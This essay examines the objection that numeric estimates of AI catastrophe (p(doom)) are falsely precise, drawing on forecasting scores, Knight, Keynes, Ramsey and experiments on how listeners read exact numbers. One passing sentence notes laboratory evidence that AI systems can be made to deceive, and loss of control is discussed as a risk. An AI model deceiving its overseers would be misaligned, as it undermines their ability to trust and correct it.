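# The false-precision objection to numeric credences about AI catastrophe

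## The figures and the complaint about them

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often state the chance of an AI catastrophe as a percentage. This figure is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and it expresses a person's degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics object that such figures are falsely precise, a complaint much older than AI. They argue that someone who says "15%" claims an exactness nobody could have about an unprecedented event, and that no result will arrive in time to show the error.

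The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 6 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned publicly and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Two days later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the post at length, including Hubinger's caveat that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

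Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. It also describes how people inside and outside AI labs can interpret a figure like Hubinger's differently. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from a plane or a drug, and by that standard one in ten is intolerable.

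Within about two weeks several writers had replied that the number was invented. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that rain forecasts are based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of safety data, while extinction by AI has no such baseline. In her view, a better formula would not help, because there are no measurements to put into it, and averaging many experts' guesses only replaces several baseless numbers with one. She argues that the public is really trusting the speaker's reputation. She draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction have no special evidence or models to use.

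*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, by the engineer Jake Gold (2026), puts more weight on what listeners infer. Gold argues that when a head of alignment science says "10%", most people outside the field take it for an expert estimate, even though no established field has a track record of predicting such an event. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates at least had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to reason from. Gold grants that technical people can use probabilities to compare their beliefs and revise them as news comes in, but objects to stating them in public because "warning people does not require a made-up probability".

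Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, similarly objected to presenting subjective hunches as objective statistics, and also criticized people who give a range. The objection applies less to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Wright quotes as thinking the chance is above zero but never having known how to put an exact number on it.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying expert predictions, found many of them too vague for anyone to hold the expert to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. He also suspects that trading p(doom) figures, even good ones, is a poor way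 to start a conversation about what to do. He gives the example of a mainframe maker that forecast world demand for computing power without seriously considering what form that power would take. The forecast may have been accurate, but it would still have given the company no warning of laptops and game consoles.

Some of these writers also suspect that the figures are meant as marketing, or to draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. They may be right, but a speaker's motive doesn't affect how precisely anyone can judge the risk, since people can give overprecise figures honestly or correct ones for cynical reasons.

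Hubinger's post was an odd target for a charge of false precision, because ">10%" only sets a lower bound. To say it sincerely, he needs only to be able to tell a risk above one in ten from a risk below it. Shendruk paraphrases it as "a one in ten chance", which is a more exact claim. She and Gold mainly object that there are no grounds for any number, and their arguments, if they work, count against "more than 10%" as much as against "15%". A complaint about exactness is narrower, since one could accept that the risk is somewhere above 10% and still think it silly to call it 15%.

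Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction by AI, also objects to p(doom), even though Shendruk lists his figure as above 95%. He would rather have estimates of the chance of doom given particular actions, because a single figure mixes how dangerous a course of action is with a guess about whether people will take it. Two people with the same figure may expect very different things to happen. He adds that most people lack the training in calibration needed to give such a number meaningfully, and that in conversation it works as a kind of astrological sign.

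### Credences and how forecasters score them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Every p(doom) is a credence. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the fullest published version of the objection, uses the example of a meeting. When you give a 50% chance that a meeting will waste your time, you are expressing how confident you feel given the agenda and the guest list, without consulting a record of past meetings. The rules of probability require only that your credences be consistent with each other, so you cannot also give the meeting a 70% chance of being useful. A coin's 50% chance of heads is a different kind of probability, which anyone can check by tossing the coin a thousand times.

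Credences make contact with the world when somebody keeps score. A forecasting question resolves when its outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(probability − outcome)²

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Scorers average this over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better.

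Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If someone whose credence is 60% reports that figure, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 90% worsens the expected score to 0.33, and reporting 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens. No other figure gives a better expected score than 60%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can only be judged over a record of forecasts, because a single forecast of 20% is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Cosmos Institute notes that when a good forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the figure is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things and roughly 17% of them came true. The dispute over p(doom) is largely about whether such a record is a reason to trust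 a forecast quite unlike anything in it.

### Precision is one property among several

The precision of a stated probability is how finely it is distinguished from nearby values, whether or not it is accurate. "24.566%" is more precise than "about a quarter". *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) describes an invented forecaster, Overprecise Omar, who gives North Korea a 24.566% probability of testing an intercontinental missile in 2022. Omar always gives this many digits, but his record shows that his figures are more or less random within any ten-point range, so events he puts at 5% happen as often as those he puts at 15%. Four of his five digits are therefore probably noise, and a listener would be wrong to take them as a sign of careful work.

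Omar need not be a bad forecaster. If the events he places in the twenties happen about a quarter of the time, he is decently calibrated at the level of tens, and his rounded numbers are useful. niplav also insists that removing more and more digits eventually makes forecasts worse on average, because the rounding begins to erase something the forecaster knew. This suggests defining a digit as falsely precise if dropping it does not reduce accuracy over many forecasts. To find the point where accuracy starts to fall, niplav blurs a set of resolved forecasts slightly, scores them again, and increases the blur until the score gets worse. Because the test needs many resolved forecasts, it can detect false precision in Omar's numbers, but nobody can run it directly on a credence about extinction.

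A forecast about a fair coin shows the opposite combination, since it can be precise and calibrated but not accurate. Someone who puts heads at 50% could write 50.000%, and every digit would be warranted. They are also perfectly calibrated, since half of the tosses come up heads. But their Brier score, which measures accuracy, is 0.25 on every toss, the same as that of a person who answers "50%" to every question without reading it.

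The 50% credence that a coin known to be fair will land heads is also as resilient as a credence can be, meaning that further evidence or thought would be expected to move it very little. Omar's missile forecast is probably less resilient. So is a 50% credence that some bill will pass in a parliament one has never followed, since an hour's reading might move it to 20% or 90%. The coin and the bill get the same number, so the number alone doesn't show how resilient a credence is. Much of the trouble over p(doom) comes from listeners who assume that an exact figure is a resilient one. Whether a speaker can prevent this by stating the resilience separately is another question.

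### The objection as an argument

With these terms the complaint can be set out in four steps.

1. Anyone who says "15%" gives listeners to understand that they can tell 15% from nearby figures.
2. The speaker has no data or model that would support such a distinction.
3. No outcome will ever correct the figure.
4. So the figure misleads, and words, a range or silence would be better.

The first step is that listeners infer from a stated probability that the speaker can tell 15% from 16%. Dean Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, gives a reason to believe this. Most of the probabilities that ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from well-understood procedures, so when an apparent expert states one, they assume a procedure behind it. Valentine says you would be angry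 if a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to having guessed, even if the guess was sincere. This shows that people infer a method, but not that they infer the ability to distinguish such close probabilities.

Cosmos Institute gives the best statement of the second step. During the COVID pandemic, modellers estimated the fatality rate from hospital admissions and case severity, then tested the estimate against deaths. AI researchers also have evidence that AI systems can be made to deceive in laboratory conditions, and they know some of the ways current alignment methods fail. But they have no model for calculating the chance of extinction from these findings. Arriving at a "15% chance of extinction" therefore requires a series of further judgments about how well future safeguards will generalise and how governments will react.

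The third step is also prominent in the Cosmos Institute essay, which asks what could show that a 30% credence in catastrophe was wrong. Someone with that credence also gives a 70% chance to things going well, so neither outcome would show that the number was wrong. After a catastrophe, there may also be nobody left to discuss it.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. A researcher who says "15%" to colleagues who all take it to mean "unlikely but far from impossible" doesn't mislead them about precision, even if the number has no model behind it and no prospect of being scored. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to compute its chance of hitting the Earth. If the asteroid were large enough to kill everyone, the number would still have a model behind it, but nobody would be left to score it after an impact. A tourist's guess at the result of a foreign election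 has no data or model behind it, but it can be checked against the vote count within days. A critic therefore has to support each premise separately, and evidence against one doesn't refute the others.

The fourth step needs more than the first three. Even if "15%" misleads, the alternatives may mislead as much or tell the listener less. Valentine lists several and finds a drawback in each. A speaker can surround the number with caveats, which works until somebody quotes the number alone. "A small but serious chance" can be quoted alone without misleading, but it omits the estimate. The median from a survey of researchers accurately describes the survey but doesn't give the speaker's own view. A speaker who declines to give a figure while insisting that the risk is far too high conveys hardly anything.

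The critics disagree about what should replace the numbers. Wright objects to ranges such as "10% to 25%" as well as to single figures. Gold wants people to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability. Cosmos Institute wants researchers to stick to claims that an experiment can refute, such as that a particular training method will produce deception. It adds that governments already pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic. That is a fair reply to the view that institutions cannot act without a number, but it does not show that they act as well without one. Anyone choosing between two uses of the same budget will compare the risks somehow, even if they do not say so.

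### Fifteen per cent against two

Suppose two people state their credence that AI will have killed all humans by the end of 2036. One says 15% and the other says 2%.

Much apparent disagreement about p(doom) comes from people estimating the chances of different events or using different deadlines. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. Wright notes that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. His later figure of ">10%" does not necessarily show that he changed his mind, because it is for the death of everyone within ten years, while the earlier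 figure, as Wright quotes it, has no deadline.

Dates cause as much confusion. At one point Shendruk gives Hubinger's horizon as 2030, but Hubinger had said "within the next decade". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over the four years to 2030 would amount to about 23% over ten years, so the error more than doubles the ten-year risk attributed to him. Once the event and the date are fixed, the two people in the example cannot both have the right credence on the same evidence. The question is then whether the difference between their numbers means anything.

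The objection faces two tests, and it is much stronger on the first, which is whether people can tell a 15% chance from a 16% chance. If one person says 15% and another says 16%, it is hard to believe that either could explain why the other is wrong, or that any decision would depend on the difference. If false precision means claiming to make that distinction, the charge looks plausible before anyone has gathered evidence.

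The person who says 15% is thirteen percentage points above the one who says 2%. niplav argues for measuring such gaps by odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, since a step near the end of the scale can be a large change of opinion. The odds at 16% are only 8% higher than at 15%, but the odds at 15% are almost nine times those at 2%. A gap that large could easily reflect something the two people could argue about, such as how soon superintelligence will come or whether present alignment methods will work on it. If both said only "unlikely", their answers would not show this difference.

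Waiting for the outcome would help very little with either comparison. If humanity survives to 2037, the 15% forecast scores 0.0225 and the 2% forecast scores 0.0004. The 2% forecast does better, but forecasts can be scored only if someone survives, and survival always favours the lower forecast. Survival would also be weak evidence about which figure was right. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right should move from 50% to about 54% in favour of the 2%. Between 15% and 16%, the onlooker should move only from 50% to 50.3% in favour of the 15%. The third step of the objection therefore needs a small amendment, because a dated forecast does resolve if the world survives, though the result would correct very little.

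The two comparisons also separate critics who sound alike. A critic who thinks only the last digit is noise can accept "somewhere between 10% and 20%" in place of 15% and still take the disagreement with 2% seriously. Shendruk's position is more radical. If the figure is a hunch with nothing behind it, the gap between 15% and 2% is as meaningless as the gap between 15% and 16%, and rounding doesn't help. To answer the proposal to use words instead, a defender of numeric credences needs to show only that people who say 15% differ from people who say 2% in some way that the words would not convey, even if nobody can tell 15% from 16%.

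## Whether an estimate needs data or a model behind it

The second step of the objection is that nobody has data or a model to support a figure like 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful case for this claim in their 2024 paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, they write, you would ask for their evidence, because a probability alone is no reason to believe it. They argue that a forecaster can offer a sceptic only three kinds of support: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

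An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but in car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave had to compare it to, say, failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster is unsure about.

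A good enough theory can support a numeric estimate without data from past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one by one, for a jewel hidden in one of them. The only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust holds the jewel.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this sort of reasoning, helped by past cases, works for only one existential risk, asteroid impact. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. From these they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend the relationship to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, then give the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the skies and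 ruin world agriculture. Together these give a probability for an unprecedented event. With AI the unknowns are technical progress and governance, and nobody knows how to work out an equivalent relationship for them. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

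The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept as a separate source of knowledge. They argue that an intuition about AI has to draw on past cases or on some theory, even if the forecaster can't say which, so appealing to judgment is only a way to avoid explaining the estimate. In their view, a good track record on other questions can't replace that explanation, because it doesn't show that the forecaster is reliable on this one. They also read the reasons that participants in a long forecasting tournament gave for their estimates of extinction risk. The forecasters raised the possibility that an AI would cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but point out that ordinary people speculate about superintelligence in the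 same way.

They add that even a forecaster with a credible model would have to allow for the model being wrong, and no model can supply that probability. This is correct, but it applies to asteroids too. Anyone who uses the impact curve must decide how far to trust it, without a second curve to consult. So the asteroid figure also contains a guess, though a much smaller one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. The second step is therefore too strong if it means that only some numbers rest on judgment. It seems more accurate to say that a p(doom) rests almost entirely on judgment, while an asteroid estimate depends on it very little.

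### Mill, Knight and Keynes

Philosophers and economists had this argument long before AI. In the first edition of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill attacked the mathematician Laplace for allowing ignorance any part in probability. Mill held that we may call two events equally probable only when experience has shown that they happen equally often, not merely when we have no reason to expect one over the other. He thought a rational person would need strong evidence to believe that "our ignorance can be coined into science". On this view, a probability for an unprecedented event is meaningless, not just imprecise.

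Mill withdrew the attack three years later. Skyrms (2018), in *Mill's Conversion*, traces the change largely to a letter from the astronomer John Herschel. Herschel wrote that no card player has seen spades turn up as trumps exactly as often as hearts, and that the two counts may differ by hundreds, yet every player believes the chances are equal. He added that people will bet on a new pair of dice without having tested a million pairs to learn how many are loaded. His point was that a likelihood is always a judgment, whether it rests on a hundred thousand trials or none. The dice are the better example for p(doom), because they show that even someone with a long record of past cases must judge whether the next case resembles them.

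Critics of p(doom) more often cite the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability, which correspond roughly to Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes. A mathematician can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. An insurer has to find the chance of a house fire by counting fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to make an estimate, because there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and the rest "uncertainty". The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses this distinction to argue that p(doom) turns uncertainty into a number that merely looks like a risk.

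The essay also reports that Knight thought the two were different in kind. He did insist on separating them sharply, but he also wrote that the step from insurance statistics to a unique judgment is "a matter of degree only", since no two insured buildings are quite alike and almost every decision can be compared with others to some extent. He stressed that the manufacturer forms a judgment of probability and also judges how far to trust it. Other people can assess the manufacturer by how earlier judgments on all sorts of matters turned out, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments now do. But Knight called it "fatally misleading" to treat the resulting fraction as an objective probability.

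Keynes (1937) bluntly stated the sceptical view in *The General Theory of Employment*. He argued that nobody has scientific grounds for calculating the probability of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time or when a new invention will become obsolete. "We simply do not know", he wrote. Yet he added that the need to act compels us to behave exactly as if we had multiplied each possible advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added them up. Keynes was describing an awkward fact about practical people and accusing economists of hiding it, so he was not defending the publication of such numbers. But he recognised that people still have to make the decision without a number.

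### Whether a credence can be wrong about the world

Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the error. Someone who moves their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by imagining a different route to disaster has nothing outside their own mind to check the new figure against.

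A defender may reply that p(doom) is a degree of belief and needs no reference class. The essay treats this reply as a concession. It argues that if a credence only has to be coherent with a person's other credences, no fact could show it to be mistaken, so it carries no information about the world. Even a figure that matched the true risk would do so by luck. The essay calls such a figure a "Gettier probability", after philosophers' examples of justified beliefs that are true only by accident.

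Extinction by AI might count as a new technology going wrong, as a catastrophe for a species or as a transition in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and we have no basis for choosing among them. According to the essay, the philosopher Alan Hájek showed that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, so the defender can't avoid it by calling the estimate a personal belief.

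Hájek makes a more limited claim in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. He argues that some versions of the subjectivist interpretation have their own form of the problem, as do some versions of the classical interpretation (probability as a share of equally possible cases), the logical interpretation (as the support evidence gives to a claim) and the propensity interpretation (as a physical tendency). He allows that other versions seem to avoid it, including subjectivism that requires only coherence, but he thinks these leave it obscure why probability should guide what anyone believes or does. This supports the essay's complaint about bare coherence more than its claim about reference classes.

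Hájek's reference class problem isn't specific to extinction. A child born in London in 1662 was also born in a particular parish to rich or poor parents, and each description might have given a different chance of reaching the age of six. Graunt's figure of 36 in 100 relied on only one of these descriptions. If the reference class problem were enough to discredit p(doom), it would also discredit any probability applied to a single child. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* helps explain why insurers are still in a better position. Statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for any one prediction. An insurer only needs to be right across all its customers, whereas an extinction estimate concerns a single case.

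The essay's central argument fails as it stands, because coherence is only a minimum requirement for credences. Someone whose beliefs are all consistent with a flat Earth is still wrong about its shape. Cosmos Institute itself applies a stricter standard when it criticizes the investor Marc Andreessen's p(doom) of 0% on the ground that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested. An estimate of 0% is coherent but doesn't fit the evidence, and the same may be true of 99.99%. Fit with the evidence is a loose standard, though. It rules out the extremes but probably isn't enough to choose between 5% and 7.5%, so the complaint still holds for differences that small.

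### What a bet can measure

The standard answer to Mill's early view is that a person's credence can be measured by the odds they will accept. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in *Truth and probability* (1931), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar account in *La prévision* (1937). For example, a ticket might pay $100 if a certain bill becomes law. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $15, your credence that the bill will become law is 15%, even if nobody has seen it voted on before.

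The same device explains the demand for coherence. Suppose you also set a price of $75 on a ticket that pays $100 if the bill fails. Somebody can then buy both tickets from you for $90, and since one of them must pay, you will hand over $100 and lose $10 whether or not the bill passes. Bettors call a set of bets like this a "book" against you. You can prevent it only by setting two prices that add up to $100.

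An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody could collect the winnings. Instead, the pessimist can receive money now and repay it only if the world survives. Ignoring interest, a person with a 15% credence in extinction by the end of 2036 should be willing to take $100 today and repay about $118 in 2037. At 2% the repayment is about $102, and at 16% about $119. Ordinary interest of 4% a year would add $48 over ten years, so although the bet gives "15%" a meaning, it is a poor way to measure someone's credence without knowing a good deal about their finances.

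The betting account defeats the claim that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless. It doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) is any good, since a person at 95% and a person at 2% can both avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Ramsey didn't claim otherwise, and he kept the study of consistency, which he called the "lesser logic", apart from a larger logic concerned with discovery. The betting account belongs to the lesser logic, so it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's questions, which belong to the larger one.

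### Probabilities for things that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), where he defends giving probabilities to events such as a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century. He argues partly that numbers are convenient. People will probably not reach Pluto by 2050 and will certainly not reach the Andromeda galaxy, but a speaker limited to "very unlikely" has to put both in the same category.

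Alexander's second argument is that a probability doesn't show how much the speaker knows and isn't meant to. A speaker can give 50% both for a fair coin and for something they know almost nothing about. He compares this to the word "no", which is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which none have. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask. If Alexander is right, someone who gives a figure of 15% isn't claiming to have data or a model, so lacking them doesn't make the figure dishonest. Listeners may still take it as such a claim.

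Alexander's strongest argument for one-off forecasts concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. When they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, the figure 17% has properties that 38% lacks. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters tend to arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would make more money than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call this figure the probability of impeachment. For anyone with a metaphysical objection to that word, he offers "shmrobability" instead, and he gives his own shmrobability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100 as 20%.

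That last step needs more support, because Alexander doesn't show that his 20% has the calibration, agreement and usefulness that made the 17% credible. There is plainly less agreement, since estimates of extinction by AI differ by orders of magnitude. He partly concedes this later in the post, where he says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. This claim is more modest than the one about Samotsvety and easier to defend.

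Alexander supports this by arguing that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd show that they know something. For example, they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode whose hosts don't defend the frequency view either, attacks the 50% claim. They have a point, which is close to Mill's against Laplace. Total ignorance gives "destroyed" a probability of 50% if the only alternative is "not destroyed", but a third if the alternatives are "damaged" and "unharmed". But Alexander doesn't need the claim, because nobody is totally ignorant about AI and his walnut comparison works without any starting figure.

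Cosmos Institute replies to the shmrobability move that the number is either a rough heuristic, which nobody should put into an expected-value calculation, or a serious input to policy, which must meet the standards for such inputs. But whether a rough number is good enough depends on the calculation. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe, and any reduction of more than half a percentage point would justify its cost. The precaution is then worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%, so two people who put the risk at 2% and 15% can agree to adopt it. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 10%, and they would disagree about whether to adopt it. Cosmos Institute's warning against using rough numbers applies to this second case.

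### Acting on a number and acting without one

People who decline to give a number still have the belief behind it. An official who has to decide on the cheaper precaution, refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing has acted like someone who puts the risk below 1%. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, the economist Milton Friedman dismissed Knight's distinction for a similar reason. He argued that we can treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. But the official's inaction is compatible with an estimate of 0.9%, with one of 0.001% and with never having thought about the risk. So the argument shows that choices about AI involve some view of how likely disaster is, at least compared with a threshold, but not that everyone has an exact figure in mind.

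In the notes to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events and have no objection in principle to giving them probabilities. They call their argument empirical. They say forecasts of extinction by AI are extremely unreliable and lack justification, though in theory that could change. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, but they don't mind them as an academic exercise and think companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful.

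Narayanan and Kapoor argue from political philosophy that the state, in a liberal democracy, should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers you odds on the Kentucky Derby owes you no explanation, because you can decline the bet. But a government that uses a probability to justify a policy does owe one, and can only get it from the forecaster. The need to explain is greater when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly, as they would if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly.

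Neither the betting account nor Alexander's post answers this argument. A minister's willingness to bet at certain odds doesn't give a company a reason to give up its business. But the argument is about justification in general and hardly depends on the estimate being a number. A minister who says only that the danger is "grave" has explained no more than one who says only "10%". A forecaster who says 10% and sets out the reasons gives the public something to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who read the rationales from one forecasting tournament, praise it for doing this.

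The argument also covers only one side of the decision. If governments leave developers alone, people who think the danger is serious must bear a risk that they reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a respectable principle, but it settles who must argue first and leaves the size of the risk open. They also make a claim about the risk themselves when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it. That claim is a judgment of probability even without a percentage, and it has no more support from a reference class or theory than a p(doom) does.

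### No basis, or too fine

The complaint that a figure such as 15% has no basis is easily confused with the complaint that it is more precise than its basis allows. Ramsey had the second worry about his own work. Bradley (2004) recounts in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey declined to work out all the details of his theory because that would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Someone who objects in this way accepts that the first two places are valid.

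If there were no basis for estimating p(doom), using words instead of numbers would not help. "Unlikely" puts the chance below one half, "a serious risk" puts it well above zero, and "negligible" puts it close to zero. Each needs some evidence, so a critic who thinks there is none should give up all three along with "15%", though few critics do. Gold wants people to keep warning the public without giving probabilities, but a warning has little point unless the chance is more than negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor commend the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction for its bluntness, though they disagree with it. The statement contains no number, but it ranks the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that comparison needs as much support as a percentage would.

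Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs offer qualitative insights, but deny that these insights justify a number. On that view, there is a coarse basis for an estimate. It might support "unlikely but far from negligible" and still be too weak to separate 15% from 16%. Whether it is also too weak to separate 15% from 2% depends on how informative those insights and later evidence from AI research are.

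## What people infer from an exact figure

The objection depends first on a claim about listeners, because a figure based on very thin evidence needn't mislead anyone who knows how thin the evidence is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that listeners do know. Like Valentine, they think listeners assume a method behind a number, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they write that we have a strong bias towards treating a risk with a number attached as more valid than one described in words. The objection also needs a narrower claim, that people who hear "15%" think the speaker can tell that the probability is 15% and not 14% or 16%. Psychologists and linguists have tested both claims, though mostly with prices, delivery dates and marbles.

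### Round numbers and sharp ones

A road sign near Zurich airport warns drivers of a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find the figure comically exact, though 100 metres would not seem odd. The linguist Manfred Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* explains the difference by what else the speaker could have said. People prefer short, familiar number words, so anyone who meant "around 38" would have said "forty". A listener who hears "thirty-eight" therefore concludes that the speaker means exactly 38. "Forty" could be exact or rough, but the rough reading is more likely to be right, because a quantity is more likely to lie between 36 and 44 than to be exactly 40.

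What counts as round depends on the scale. Krifka notes that "forty-five minutes" sounds looser than "forty minutes", presumably because three quarters of an hour is a natural unit on a clock. For percentages, the natural units are probably tens and fives. Someone who vaguely believes that a risk is between 12% and 18% will almost always say 15% rather than 16%. If Krifka is right, only a person who says "16%" implies that they can tell 15% and 16% apart.

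Listeners ought to reason this way, and Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, tested whether people do. They found that people know speakers use round numbers loosely. Participants were more willing to accept "30 marbles" as a reasonable description of a bowl holding 33 than "32 marbles" as a reasonable description of a bowl holding 35.

The results changed when the researchers asked what the speaker had meant. When the speaker said "30 marbles", only about 10% of participants agreed that, according to the speaker, there were 27 to 33. This was close to the 6% who agreed when the speaker said "exactly 30", and "32" produced almost the same answers as "30". Some participants might have objected to the specific range, so another experiment used "close to 30" instead. Agreement rose to 37%, still far below the 87% who agreed when the speaker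 said "about 30". Katzir and Ariel conclude that listeners don't bother to work out why a speaker chose a round number, and take it at face value.

Marbles are a hard case for Krifka because anyone can count them. Nobody can count the chance of a catastrophe, so listeners may interpret a probability less strictly. Katzir and Ariel also cite an experiment in which people were less inclined to think a price was exact if it was round. It seems that people will accept "15%" as a rough figure if somebody raises the question, but that many won't think of it that way unprompted.

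### Exactness as a sign of knowledge

A more exact figure can also change how much people rely on the speaker. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) gave people the same length of time in different units. They told 90 students how long a construction project would take and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely finishing dates on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 days apart for "12 months" and 84 days apart for "52 weeks". In another experiment, people chose between two satellite navigation devices for a 90-minute hike. When the descriptions gave battery life in hours, 26% trusted the cheaper device, which was listed as lasting "up to 2 hours". When the descriptions used minutes, 57% trusted the same device to last "up to 120 minutes".

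This happened only when people thought the speaker was in a position to know. Participants read that a new car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and estimated how late it would be if the launch slipped. When the forecast came from the company's chief research officer, they expected a delay of 17.6 months after "2 years" and 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the estimates were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also disappeared when a power company with a history of falsifying its accounts promised to restore electricity within "96 hours" instead of "4 days".

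Unlike these experiments, which varied the unit, Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, kept the unit fixed and varied the digits, once with a percentage. They told participants that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots, and asked them to guess the figure for the player ranked eighth. The average guess was 41.0% after "50%" and 47.3% after "50.2%", a difference of 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of one digit. The difference did not appear when people guessed the figure for the player ranked 108th, for whom 0.2 percentage points near the top of the ranking could hardly matter.

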